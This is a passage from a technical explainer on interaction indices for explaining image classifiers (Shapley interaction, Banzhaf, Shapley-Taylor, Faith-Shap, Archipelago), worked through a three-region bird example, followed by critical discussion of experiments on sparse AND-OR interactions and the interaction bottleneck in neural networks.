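The contributions aren't dividends either, because the backbone scores everything visible in a group, including what its regions contribute separately. Overlapping groups therefore count some effects twice. For the bird, the groups "beak and eye" and "beak, eye and wing" would score 6 and 14 before weighting, while their dividends are 4 and 6.

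## Interaction indices worked out on three image regions

Sum-of-Parts learns which groups of regions to score, whereas an interaction index applies a fixed rule to every group up to a chosen size. Listing a dividend for every group would take too many numbers, so a readable explanation has to be limited to small groups, often pairs. If it stops at pairs, the index needs a rule for the joint effects of three or more regions. For the bird, that rule determines how to assign the 6 points that the score gains only when beak, eye and wing are all visible.

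### Four axioms that leave the answer open

The Shapley value is the only way to score single regions that satisfies four axioms. Each has a version for groups:

- Linearity, as in the previous section: adding two scores adds their numbers.
- Dummy: a region that always adds the same amount gets that amount, and every larger group containing it gets zero.
- Symmetry: regions that play the same role get the same numbers.
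- Efficiency (called completeness in the previous section): all the numbers together add up to v(all) − v(none). *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes this as distributing the total over groups instead of single regions.

Any table of scores is a sum of dividends, so a linear index is determined by how it divides each dividend. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) describes attribution and interaction methods in general as rules for distributing such pure joint effects.

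The bird's three-way effect is 6. If only single regions get numbers, symmetry requires their three shares to be equal and efficiency requires them to add up to 6, so each region gets 2. If pairs get numbers too, symmetry requires each region to get the same share x and each pair the same share y. Efficiency then requires 3x + 3y = 6, which is one equation with two unknowns.

One solution is x = 2 and y = 0. The ordinary Shapley values, with a zero for every pair, satisfy all four axioms even though they include no interactions. Each index adds a condition to get a unique answer, and two of them give up efficiency. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) calls the choice of a unique extension an open question.

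| Index | Linearity, dummy, symmetry | Efficiency | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | yes | no | recursion from Shapley values |
| Banzhaf interaction | yes | no | recursion from Banzhaf values |
| Shapley-Taylor | yes | yes | smaller groups get no share of larger effects |
| Faith-Shap | yes | yes | best fit to the masked scores |

For the bird, the four indices give these numbers:

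| Index | Beak | Eye | Wing | Beak and eye | Beak and wing | Eye and wing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 25.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 14 |

Much of the difference comes from the three-way effect of 6:

| Index | Share of each single region | Share of each pair | Total handed out |
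|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1.5 | 3 | 13.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Faith-Shap | −1 | 3 | 6 |

### Averaging over what else is visible

The beak has a large Shapley value, 5, but this doesn't show whether the beak raises the score on its own or only when other regions are visible. *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Grabisch and Roubens, 1999) addresses this by averaging the interaction between two regions over the possible sets of other visible regions. The paper is about players in a game rather than image regions, but the mathematics is the same.

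The recursive axiom defines the interaction of two regions as one region's Shapley value when the other is always visible, minus its Shapley value when the other is always masked. If the eye is always visible, the beak adds 5 when it comes before the wing and 11 when it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 8. If the eye is always masked, the beak adds 1 in either order, so its value is 1. The interaction of the beak and the eye is therefore 8 − 1 = 7.

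Grabisch and Roubens prove that this axiom, together with linearity, dummy and symmetry, extends the Shapley value in only one way. In dividends, the result is

Shapley interaction index of S = the sum, over every set T that contains S, of m(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1)

A pair therefore gets all of its own dividend, half of any three-way dividend it belongs to, a third of any four-way one, and so on. The beak and eye pair gets 4 + 6/2 = 7, and each of the other two pairs gets 0 + 6/2 = 3.

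Starting from the Banzhaf value (the equal-weight fit of the LIME section) instead of the Shapley value gives

Banzhaf interaction index of S = the sum, over every set T that contains S, of m(T) / 2^(|T| − |S|)

The pairs again get 7, 3 and 3, but only because the bird has just three regions. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens explain in *Equivalent Representations of a Set Function* that the Banzhaf index treats every set of other visible regions as equally likely, while the Shapley interaction index treats every number of other visible regions as equally likely. When the wing is the only other region, both indices average the interaction with the wing masked (4) and with it visible (10), which gives 7.

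The Banzhaf index has a useful property for images called generalised 2-efficiency. When two regions are merged, the Banzhaf value of the new region is the sum of their values. The beak and eye have Banzhaf values of 4.5 each, and a "head" region covering both has a value of 9. Their Shapley values are 5 each, but the merged head gets 9 rather than 10, so the total Shapley value depends on whether the segmentation splits the head in two. Banzhaf interactions also add when regions are merged. The interaction between head and wing is 6, the sum of the beak-wing and eye-wing interactions, which are 3 each.

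### Shapley-Taylor: larger effects go to the largest groups

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, wanted numbers that add up to the prediction. They replaced the recursive axiom with efficiency and a new condition, the interaction distribution axiom. It says that the joint effect of a set never counts towards a smaller group, unless that group is of the largest size the index reports. If the largest size is k, then

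Shapley-Taylor index of S = m(S), if S has fewer than k regions

Shapley-Taylor index of S = the sum, over every set T that contains S, of m(T) / (the number of groups of k regions in T), if S has k regions

For the bird with k = 2, the single regions keep their dividends of 1, 1 and 2. The three pairs share the three-way effect equally, so the beak-eye pair gets 4 + 2 = 6 and the other two pairs get 2 each.

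You can get the same numbers by revealing the regions in random order. For each pair, you calculate the interaction when the only other visible regions are those revealed before both members of the pair, then average over all orders. The wing comes before both the beak and the eye in a third of the orders, so their average interaction is (2/3) × 4 + (1/3) × 10 = 6.

The Shapley-Taylor index is named after the Taylor series, which uses exact derivatives at a starting point up to some order and puts everything else into a remainder. In the index, the groups of the largest reported size, k, serve as the remainder, so their scores depend on k. Raising k from 2 to 3 adds the group of all three regions and lowers the score for the beak and eye from 6 to 4, which is the pair's own dividend. The pair's Shapley interaction index is 7 regardless of k.

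### Faith-Shap: adding pairs to the regression

Kernel SHAP finds Shapley values by fitting one number per region to the scores of masked images. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) keeps its weights and its requirement to match the scores of the empty and full images exactly, but also fits a number for every group of regions up to the chosen size. The paper proves that these are the only weights for which an index fitted this way satisfies all four axioms.

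Their general formula covers any group size. For groups of up to two regions it simplifies to

Faith-Shap of a pair = the sum, over every set T that contains the pair, of m(T) × 6 / (|T| × (|T| + 1))

Faith-Shap of a single region i = m(i) − the sum, over every set T of three or more regions that contains i, of m(T) × 2(|T| − 2) / (|T| × (|T| + 1))

A three-way effect adds half its size to each pair and subtracts a sixth from each single region. For the bird, where the effect is 6 points, each of the three pairs gains 3 and each of the three single regions loses 1, which adds 9 − 3 = 6 points to the total.

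To predict the score of a masked image, you add the numbers of all visible regions and of all pairs in which both regions are visible:

| Visible regions | Actual score | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| beak | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| eye | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| wing | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| beak and eye | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| beak and wing | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| eye and wing | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| all | 14 | 14 | 14 |

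Faith-Shap is wrong by 1 on all six partly masked images, while Shapley-Taylor is exact for single regions and wrong by 2 for pairs. The squared errors add up to 6 for Faith-Shap and 12 for Shapley-Taylor, compared with 124 for the Shapley values without pairs, so including pairs reduces the error much more than the choice between the two indices does.

The better fit makes the values for single regions harder to interpret. Faith-Shap gives the beak 0, although the beak alone scores 1, because the beak's value offsets pair values that include part of the three-way effect.

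Tsai and colleagues also describe Faith-Banzhaf, a version that weights all masks equally and doesn't have to match any score exactly. Its pair numbers are the Banzhaf interactions, here 7, 3 and 3. *Approximations of Lovasz extensions and their induced interaction index* (2007) also notes that the Banzhaf index can come from an approximation problem. The Faith-Banzhaf fit explains 96.9% of the variance in the bird's eight scores, up from 73.5% for the additive fit. Only a three-way term can explain the remaining 3.1%.

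### Reading the signs

When two regions both raise the score, a positive interaction means that they complement each other, and a negative one means that they are redundant. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) compares positive interaction to taking a minimum, where one low value makes the result low, and negative interaction to taking a maximum, where one high value makes the result high. The car classifiers are the extreme cases, with an interaction of 5 when both wheels are needed and −5 when either is enough.

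The sign of the interaction has the opposite meaning for regions that lower the score. Suppose the words "bad" and "awful" each lower a film review's score by 3, but together they lower it by only 4. The words largely duplicate each other, yet their interaction is positive, at −4 + 3 + 3 = 2. You therefore need the separate effects to interpret the sign.

A negative interaction can also mean that one part changes what the other does, without the two being duplicates. Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to a language model that classifies film reviews. In a sentence calling something "the only good element" of a film, "only" and "good" each had a positive value, but their interaction was −0.375. The signs were reversed in another review, where "Never" and "forgot", which aren't duplicates either, each had a negative value and their interaction was 0.818.

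With three regions, the sign of the three-way interaction isn't enough to tell whether the classifier needs all of them or just one. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) sets out a natural expectation that an interaction index should be close to the group's value as a unit when all members have to act together, and close to minus that value when each can do the job alone. This holds for two wheels but fails for three. If any one of three wheels is enough for a score of 5, their three-way dividend is +5, the same as when the classifier needs all three. The Shapley interaction index of the whole group equals this dividend when there are only three regions in total. The index for each pair does differ between the two cases. It is −2.5 when any one wheel is enough and +2.5 when all three are needed.

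### When zero hides an interaction

If the regions contribute independently, all four indices give every pair zero. The reverse isn't true, because effects in different contexts can cancel.

Dhamdhere and colleagues use the example of a majority rule, which gives a score of 1 if at least two of three regions are visible and 0 otherwise. If the third region is masked, the score is 1 only when both of the other two are visible, so their interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If the third region is visible, either of the other two is enough, so their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The Shapley interaction index is the average of these two values, which is 0 for every pair.

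Dhamdhere and colleagues object that a majority rule consists entirely of interaction, and that an index should show this. Their index gives each pair 1/3 and each single region 0. But that positive 1/3 also hides the reversal, because it averages the same 1 and −1 with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Faith-Shap gives each pair 0 and each single region 1/3, the same scores it would give an additive classifier in which each region contributes 1/3.

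The Shapley interaction index gives −2 to the group of all three regions. They also find this value strange, but it is the change in a pair's interaction, from 1 to −1, when the third region appears.

With more regions, the indices can disagree even about the sign, because they weight context sizes differently. In an image with ten patches, every pair has eight other patches. The formulas above imply these weights for three of the nine context sizes:

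| Index | No other patch visible | Four visible | All eight visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.4% | 27% | 0.4% |
| Shapley-Taylor | 20% | 11% | 2% |
| Faith-Shap | 5% | 15% | 5% |

Suppose the ten patches show a lawn, and the score rises by 10 as soon as at least three of them are visible. With one other patch visible, a pair completes the required three and its interaction is 10. With two others visible, either member of the pair would be enough, so the interaction is −10. In every other context it is 0. The averages are:

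| Index | Interaction of each pair |
|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.22 |
| Shapley interaction | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.30 |
| Banzhaf interaction | −0.78 |

One index suggests that the patches are complementary, one that they are independent, and two that they are redundant. All four are correct averages of the same interactions. Reporting the interaction separately for each context size would show the switch from 10 to −10. Squaring the interactions before averaging also prevents cancellation but discards their signs.

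### Should pair numbers add up to the score?

Dhamdhere and colleagues mainly object that the Shapley interaction index inflates joint effects. In their example, three features each contribute 1, plus a joint effect of c when all three are present. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair c/3, for a total of c. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 1.5c. The inflation grows with the number of features in the joint effect. For a product of n features, the pair values add up to n/2 instead of 1, so a joint effect of ten regions is counted five times.

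As with occlusion scores, this is a good reason not to add the numbers, but it doesn't cast doubt on any one of them. For example, the 7 for the beak and eye is a correct average of two measured interactions.

The numbers add up if you keep the pair numbers and subtract half of each from the Shapley values of both regions in the pair. The beak then gets 5 − 7/2 − 3/2 = 0, the eye gets 0 and the wing gets 1, so the total including the pair numbers is 14. Fumagalli and colleagues describe an adjustment for any group size, called n-Shapley values. For three regions the result matches Faith-Shap, but the two generally differ when four or more regions act jointly.

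Dhamdhere and colleagues reject the adjustment because it can give a feature a negative number even when the feature raises the score by itself. In their example, they give each feature's adjusted number as 1 − c/3, but their own definition gives 1 − c/6, so the sign changes at c = 6 rather than c = 3. Their objection still holds, and it also applies to Faith-Shap, which gives the same numbers here.

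### Does Shapley-Taylor put too much on the largest groups?

Tsai and colleagues make the opposite criticism of Shapley-Taylor. The index scores a single region only by what that region does alone and assigns everything else to the pairs. They argue that this makes both sets of scores less faithful to the model.

Their example is a team of up to 11 people. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, each pair subtracts p because some pairs don't cooperate, and a person working alone earns nothing. A sensible description, they say, would give each person about 1 and each pair about −p. With p = 0.1, the indices give:

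| Index | Each person | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.5 | 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51 | −0.113 |

Shapley-Taylor makes the pairs look helpful. With p = 0.2, it gives zero to every person and every pair, although any team of two to ten people earns something. This happens because one person alone and the full team of 11 both earn nothing. When all players are alike, these two payoffs determine the Shapley-Taylor numbers for groups of up to two.

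In the other example, 11 relatives build wind turbines and get a discount for building several, so cooperation should help. But the family already owns one turbine, so a relative who joins alone pays no building cost. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair −0.29 and the Shapley interaction index gives −0.12, while Faith-Shap gives 0.07 and the Banzhaf index gives 0.09.

In both games, the payoff for one person alone is unusual, and Shapley-Taylor is most sensitive to such payoffs, so the games show how it can fail but not how often. This sensitivity matters for image classifiers because the score of a single patch comes from an image with 195 of 196 patches masked, where missingness bias can distort the score and create false interactions. Faith-Shap relies less on any one such image, but a Faith-Shap value such as 0.95 doesn't describe what a person earns alone, which is 0 in this game.

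### Archipelago's objection: the whole contribution of a group

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) raises a different objection. Interaction indices measure how far a group departs from additivity, but a user who sees a score for a group of regions may want to know the group's total contribution. For two negative words such as "bad" and "awful", Shapley-Taylor can return a positive number because the words overlap in meaning, but Tsang and colleagues think an explanation should show the pair as negative.

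They express this as an axiom called Set Attribution. If the model is a sum of separate functions of non-overlapping groups, each group should get the value of its own function. Their method, Archipelago, scores a group S with

v(S) − v(none)

which is the sum of the dividends of every non-empty set inside S. For the invented review, "bad" and "awful" together get −4 instead of the interaction of 2.

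Their counterexample to the Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices is the function

ReLU(x₁ + x₃ + 1) + ReLU(x₂) + 1

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The inputs x₁ and x₃ form a group, and Set Attribution requires the group's number to be ReLU(x₁ + x₃ + 1). Take x₁ = x₃ = 1 and a baseline of −1 for each. The group's function equals 3 with both inputs present, 1 with only one, and 0 with neither. Archipelago gives the group 3, while both indices give it 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. Tsang and colleagues prove that no baseline makes the indices return the required value for all inputs.

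The example has a small flaw because the axiom covers only functions that equal zero somewhere, and ReLU(x₂) + 1 never does. Removing the final 1 fixes this without affecting x₁ or x₃.

More importantly, Shapley-Taylor includes the rest of the pair's contribution in its scores for single inputs. It gives x₁ and x₃ a score of 1 each, and these add up to 3 with the pair's 1. The later Faith-Shap index gives the same scores in this case. Tsang and colleagues themselves say that Integrated Gradients satisfies their axiom if you sum its scores within each group. The axiom therefore rules out reading a pair's interaction as its whole contribution, but you can still recover that contribution from an efficient index when groups don't interact with one another.

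Archipelago requires the same independence between groups. It merges overlapping interactions into larger groups so that the groups' scores add up to the full score. For the bird, every pair interacts in at least one context, so all three regions merge into one group with a score of 14. That score is correct, but it doesn't show how the beak, eye and wing work together. Keeping "beak and eye" separate from "wing" would give scores of 6 and 2, which leave out the three-way effect.

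Tsang and colleagues also compared methods on ResNet152 by checking whether high scores fell on segments that people had labelled as the predicted class. They used only the top and bottom 10% of each method's scores. Archipelago's scoring rule reached an AUC of 0.919, compared with 0.786 for Integrated Gradients, 0.705 for masking the group in the full image, 0.626 for Shapley-Taylor and 0.530 for the Shapley interaction index.

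This test favours measures of total contribution. Two patches of a dog that duplicate each other should get a negative interaction, yet the test counts a low score on a dog as a mistake. The near-chance result for the Shapley interaction index therefore shows that it is poor at locating objects, which is not its purpose, but doesn't show that it measures interactions badly.

### Matching the index to the question

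Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer a way to sort out this disagreement. They distinguish a group's marginal interaction, which excludes the effects of its subgroups, from its total interaction, which adds them in, and from its average interaction, which is a weighted sum of the group's own effect and those of its subgroups. They conclude that the right method depends on the goal. For the beak and eye, different questions have these answers:

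| Question | Measure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What appears only when both are visible, with the wing masked? | Dividend | 4 |
| How much does one raise the other's contribution, averaging equally over context sizes? | Shapley interaction index | 7 |
| How much does one raise the other's contribution, averaging equally over all sets of other regions? | Banzhaf interaction index | 7 |
| What is the pair's share of the full score if single regions keep only what they score alone? | Shapley-Taylor index | 6 |
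| Which pair number belongs to the best prediction of masked scores from singles and pairs? | Faith-Shap | 7 |
| What do the two score together on a masked background? | Archipelago's scoring rule | 6 |
| What does the full image lose when both are hidden? | Occlusion of both | 12 |

The two values of 6 are equal by coincidence. Shapley-Taylor's is the pair's dividend of 4 plus a third of the three-way effect, while Archipelago's is the same 4 plus the score of 1 that each of the two regions gets alone. The three values of 7 are equal because the bird has only three regions. In a photograph with hundreds of patches, the indices would usually differ, and each would be an average over too many masks to calculate exactly.

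## Ten-patch experiments: how many interactions a network uses

With ten patches there are only 1,024 possible masks, so a computer can run the classifier on all of them and calculate every joint effect exactly. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) did this in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, with VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet. They also tested language models, with ten words or phrases as the regions, and a classifier of 3D shapes with nine parts. In every model they tested, a small fraction of the possible joint effects reproduced the scores almost perfectly.

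### AND terms and OR terms

Zhang and colleagues combine AND terms, which work like Harsanyi dividends, with OR terms, which count when at least one region in their set is visible. The predicted score of a masked image is the sum of the terms that count.

OR terms describe redundancy concisely. The car that needs only one of its two wheels has three dividends (5, 5 and −5) but only one OR term, of 5. Ten patches of lawn, any one of which is enough, have 1,023 nonzero dividends but only one OR term.

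The same scores can have many AND-OR descriptions, because "front wheel or rear wheel" equals "front" plus "rear" minus "both". Among the descriptions that predict every score closely enough, Zhang and colleagues choose the one whose terms have the smallest total absolute value. They allow an error of 2% of the average difference between the score with all ten patches visible and the score with all ten masked. For the car, that total is 5 for the OR description and 15 for the dividends, so the OR description is chosen.

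Ten regions allow 2,048 candidate terms, one AND and one OR for each set of regions. Zhang and colleagues call a term salient if it exceeds the permitted error. The models averaged between 10.2 and 79.1 salient terms per input, with no clear trend by model size. Keeping only the 100 largest terms and adding a constant to make up for the rest gave an R² of 0.997 over all masked inputs, which corresponds to a typical error of about 5% of the standard deviation of the scores. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) reports a similar count, typically no more than 50 terms per sample.

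### How much of the sparsity comes from the method

Dividends can reproduce any table of 1,024 scores exactly, so a good match alone is not evidence of anything. The evidence is the small number of terms, but the method favours this result because minimising the total absolute value pushes many terms to zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that encouraging sparsity doesn't guarantee a sparse result.

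The mathematics partly supports this conclusion. The minimisation is a linear program with 1,024 scores to match, and such a problem always has a best solution with at most 1,024 nonzero terms. The method can therefore eliminate half of the candidates for any table of scores, even a random one. Reducing the number to 79 terms requires some regularity in the scores.

The permitted error also matters, because a dividend amplifies small irregularities in the scores. The dividend of k regions is an alternating sum of 2^k scores. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that independent noise in the scores therefore gives a dividend a variance that doubles with each added region. If the noise in each score is 1% of the total effect, the noise in a six-region dividend is 8%, four times the threshold for a salient term.

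Allowing an error of 2% removes many of the irregularities, but they are part of the classifier's behaviour, not random error. The experiment therefore shows that a short list of terms closely approximates the classifier, which is a weaker result than showing that the classifier has few interactions.

One hundred terms is also not a very short list, since it is about a tenth of the number of scores. The method also picks the terms after seeing every score. An additive map of ten patches has ten numbers, and a map that also includes every pair has 55. The R² of those two simpler models on the same photographs would show how much the larger groups improve the fit.

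A short list of terms can be a poor description of a simple rule. In the earlier example, the score rises by 10 when at least three of ten patches of lawn are visible. One exact description of this rule uses 56 OR terms: 10 for each of the 45 groups of eight patches, −80 for each of the ten groups of nine, and 360 for all ten patches. That is sparse compared with 2,048 candidates, but it would be misleading to say that the classifier had learned 56 separate patterns. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AND-OR terms are not the only possible description of what a network does.

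### Which ten patches?

Zhang and colleagues divided an early feature map into a 5 × 5 grid of blocks, each corresponding to about 40 pixels of the photograph, and used the ten blocks with the highest average activation. To mask a block, they replaced its features with a fixed list of values. The other 15 blocks stayed visible throughout, so even the "fully masked" image was 60% intact. Ren, Zhang and colleagues instead drew ten patches at random from the central 36 of an 8 × 8 grid, so 84% of the grid was always visible.

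Keeping most of the image visible should reduce the crossword effect, but it also changes what the terms mean. If the bird's wing is always visible, for example, the beak and the eye have a dividend of 10 instead of 4. With 15 blocks always visible, each measured dividend is the sum of 32,768 dividends of the full 25-block image. Positive and negative dividends can cancel in this sum, and a joint effect of one tested block and several untested ones looks like the tested block's separate effect. The count for ten blocks therefore can't be extrapolated to a whole photograph.

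Replacing features instead of pixels avoids painting black squares on the photograph, but it does not fully remove the hidden content. By the receptive-field formula given earlier, each feature at that depth of ResNet-50 depends on a window 35 pixels wide, so features just outside a hidden block still contain some information from inside it.

The fixed replacement values are one choice of baseline, so repeating the count with several baselines would show whether the figure of 10 to 79 terms depends on that choice.

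The measured interactions also depend on the choice of output. These studies measure the log odds of the correct class, log(p / (1 − p)), which depends on the logits of all the other classes. Suppose there are three classes with logits of 0, and two regions each add 4 to the logit of a different wrong class. All the logits are additive, but the regions have an interaction of 2.65 in the log odds of the correct class.

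### Two conditions for sparsity

Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for why the terms are sparse. It uses the average score of all masked images with k visible regions, and requires two things of it:

- Monotonicity: the average rises with every increase in k.
- Smoothness: the rise changes only gradually. The average for k + 2 regions, minus twice the average for k + 1, plus the average for k, is never larger in size than C/n, where n is the number of regions and C is a constant.

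They report that both conditions hold for most inputs. An earlier theorem, by Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, also required the high-order derivatives of the network's output to be zero. That requirement rules out joint effects of very large groups by assumption. The newer theorem drops it, and so assumes less of what it sets out to prove.

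The two conditions alone don't guarantee sparsity. For example, we can start with an additive classifier and change its scores on the masks that leave three to seven of ten patches visible. For each number of visible patches, we add 1 to the scores of a random half of the masks and subtract 1 from the rest. All the averages stay the same, so both conditions still hold, but representing the scores now requires a very large number of terms.

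The theorem deals with this through a third quantity, η, which measures how far positive and negative terms of the same group size cancel (0 means completely). The number of salient terms is at most

M / (η × ε)

where ε is the permitted error and M is the smallest total effect that can produce the averages. Zhang and colleagues measured η instead of deriving it, and found an average of 0.247 for the image networks and 0.376 for the language models. If the full image scores 1 and the masked one 0, M is at least about 1. With η = 0.247 and ε = 0.02, the bound is then at least 200 terms, several times the number they actually found. The measured sparsity is therefore stronger than the theorem explains.

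### Small groups carry over better

To test which effects generalise, Zhang and colleagues split the training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, into two halves and trained a VGG-16 on each. They counted an effect as generalisable if it was salient in both networks with the same sign. By this measure, over 70% of the effect of single regions generalised, compared with 32.75% for groups of six. Positive effects generalised better than negative ones (42.7% against 31.6%).

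Part of the decline with group size may occur because a six-region dividend combines 64 scores, so small unsystematic differences between the two networks add up, while a single-region dividend combines only two scores. One test would be to train two networks on the same images from different random starts. If their six-region effects also disagreed, the original networks' different training images couldn't be the whole cause.

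Effects also recur across images. One network detected eyeglasses in photographs of faces, with nine facial parts as the regions. The 100 most frequent salient terms covered 83.0% of the salient terms in an average face. For 3D models of motorbikes, the figure was 68.7%. Nine regions allow about 1,000 terms, so this is far more overlap than chance would give, though faces and motorbikes are unusually uniform.

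Group size also changes during training. After 8 of 256 passes through the data, VGG-16's effects mostly involved one or two regions. The effects of larger groups grew stronger later, as the network began to overfit. Ren and colleagues found the same sequence in several kinds of network. In three of their datasets, they mislabelled 1% to 5% of the training images to make overfitting more visible. This may have exaggerated the later phase, but the sequence also appeared on Tiny-ImageNet without this mislabelling.

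Before training, most of the effect came from medium-sized groups. Ren and colleagues describe these as random patterns with no relation to the task. The number of groups of each size would alone produce much the same result, because the measure adds up the effects of all groups of a given size, and ten regions form 210 groups of six but only ten of one. If the scores were pure noise, the total dividend strength would peak at groups of six.

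### Interactions by context size

A second set of experiments measures interactions between pairs of regions and varies how many other regions are visible. In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021) averaged each pair's interaction over contexts with exactly m other visible regions. For the bird's beak and eye, this gives separate values of 4 with no other region visible (m = 0) and 10 with one other region visible (m = 1), whereas the Shapley interaction index averages the two.

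They split photographs into 16 × 16 patches, masked patches with the average pixel value, and sampled the contexts because there were too many to test them all. For each m, they took the absolute value of each pair's average and then averaged over pairs and images. The resulting curve was U-shaped, with strong interactions when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the other patches were visible and the weakest when about half were. The pattern appeared in AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, extended the finding to vision transformers, language models and 3D classifiers.

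Weak interactions don't imply the 2021 paper's conclusion that a network extracts little information from half an image, whereas people extract a lot. A network that added up separate contributions from every patch would have no interactions at any context size, yet it would get half of its evidence from half of the patches on average.

### The gradient argument, and a simpler one

Deng and colleagues attribute the curve to how networks learn. The score of the full image equals the sum of the single-region scores plus a weighted sum of the pair interactions at each context size. For the bird, the single-region scores add up to 4. The pair interactions add up to 4 with nothing else visible, which has a weight of 2/3, and to 22 with the third region visible, which has a weight of 1/3. The total is 4 + 8/3 + 22/3 = 14.

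Each training step changes the network's weights along the gradient of its output, so this step also splits into one part for each pair and context size. The interaction at context size m is an average over many contexts. If their gradients point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and the more contexts there are, the weaker the average. With n regions, the strength of learning is proportional to

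(n − m − 1) / √(number of contexts of size m)

The number of contexts is largest when m is about half of n, so learning is weak there.

The same cancellation would affect the measurement, even if training had nothing to do with it. The strength curve averages each pair's interaction over contexts before taking the absolute value, so interactions of +4 in half the contexts and −4 in the rest count as zero. If interactions were pure noise, independent from one context to the next, the curve would still be a U. For ten regions, relative to m = 0:

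| Other regions visible | Number of contexts | Strength of learning in the theorem | Measured strength if interactions were noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 28 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 28 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.11 | 1 |

The low middle of the curve could therefore mean that interactions are weak in half-masked images, or that they are strong but vary in sign. Taking the absolute value of the interaction in each context before averaging would distinguish these two cases.

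The theorem also matches the data only after an adjustment. With 100 regions, it predicts that learning at m = 49 is about 3 × 10^−15 times as strong as at m = 0. Deng and colleagues therefore put a much smaller number than the real n into the formula, arguing that networks represent images redundantly. The curves then agree well, but the agreement is weaker evidence because the number was freely chosen. A likely reason for the original mismatch is that the theorem treats the gradients in different contexts as uncorrelated, while two contexts that differ by a single patch produce almost the same image.

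The baseline may also affect the curve. At small m, nearly the whole image is a flat colour, and missingness bias can create false interactions whose size depends on how many patches are masked.

### Tests by other groups

Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University co-authored all the papers by Zhang, Ren and Deng in this section, so tests by other groups are especially valuable. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks*, applied the context-size measure to networks that process molecules and systems of particles as points joined by links. They deleted points instead of replacing them, so they used no baseline.

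The curves varied with the task. For predicting the properties of molecules, trained networks often had their strongest interactions at middle context sizes, where Deng and colleagues found the weakest. Wu and colleagues connect this with functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine a molecule's chemistry. The curves also varied with how the points were linked. In one network, which joined each point to its eight nearest neighbours, interactions tended to be strongest at a context size of about eight.

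They agree that convolutional networks favour interactions in small contexts, but report that these networks' curves seldom differ much from those of the same kind of network with random weights. That fits an explanation based on averaging or architecture better than one based on what is hard to learn. Deng and colleagues found that the U is present throughout training, which is compatible with either explanation.

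*MogaNet* (2022) treats the weakness of middle-context interactions as a fault and presents a convolutional network that, by the same measure, captures them better than existing ones. The measure is relative, though, so a higher score for middle contexts can also come from weaker interactions in very small or very large contexts.

### Training for one end of the curve

Deng and colleagues also trained networks to favour particular context sizes. They took the logits for a large set of visible patches and subtracted the logits for a smaller set inside it, scaled up by the ratio of the set sizes. If patches contributed separately, the difference would average to zero, so what remains comes from interactions. They then added a term to the training loss that either made the network classify images from this difference or made the difference useless for classification.

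The strength curves changed as intended, but accuracy hardly did. These are results for VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet, with accuracies from the 2021 paper and losses from the 2025 one:

| Interactions the training favours | Accuracy | Training loss | Test loss minus training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few other patches visible | 55.60% | 0.226 | 1.75 |
| No preference | 56.16% | 0.006 | 2.98 |
| Many other patches visible | 55.36% | 0.011 | 3.35 |

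Deng and colleagues conclude that interactions in small contexts help a network generalise, while those in large contexts help it fit its training data. But the three networks had similar accuracy, so the differences in test loss must come mostly from the confidence of their predictions, especially the wrong ones. The extra term may also work as ordinary regularisation. Many restrictions on training raise the training loss and narrow the gap to the test loss, whether or not they target interactions.

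Networks trained to favour middle contexts were about as accurate as the others, at 55.84% in the same test. Networks can therefore learn interactions in middle contexts when trained to, and a normal network doesn't seem to lose much accuracy by having few of them.

The clearest trade-off was in resistance to adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input to cause an error. On census data, a five-layer network was 42.4% accurate under attack when trained to favour small contexts, 38.2% with normal training and 7.3% when trained to favour large ones. The census data was a table with 12 columns, so the result may not carry over to photographs.

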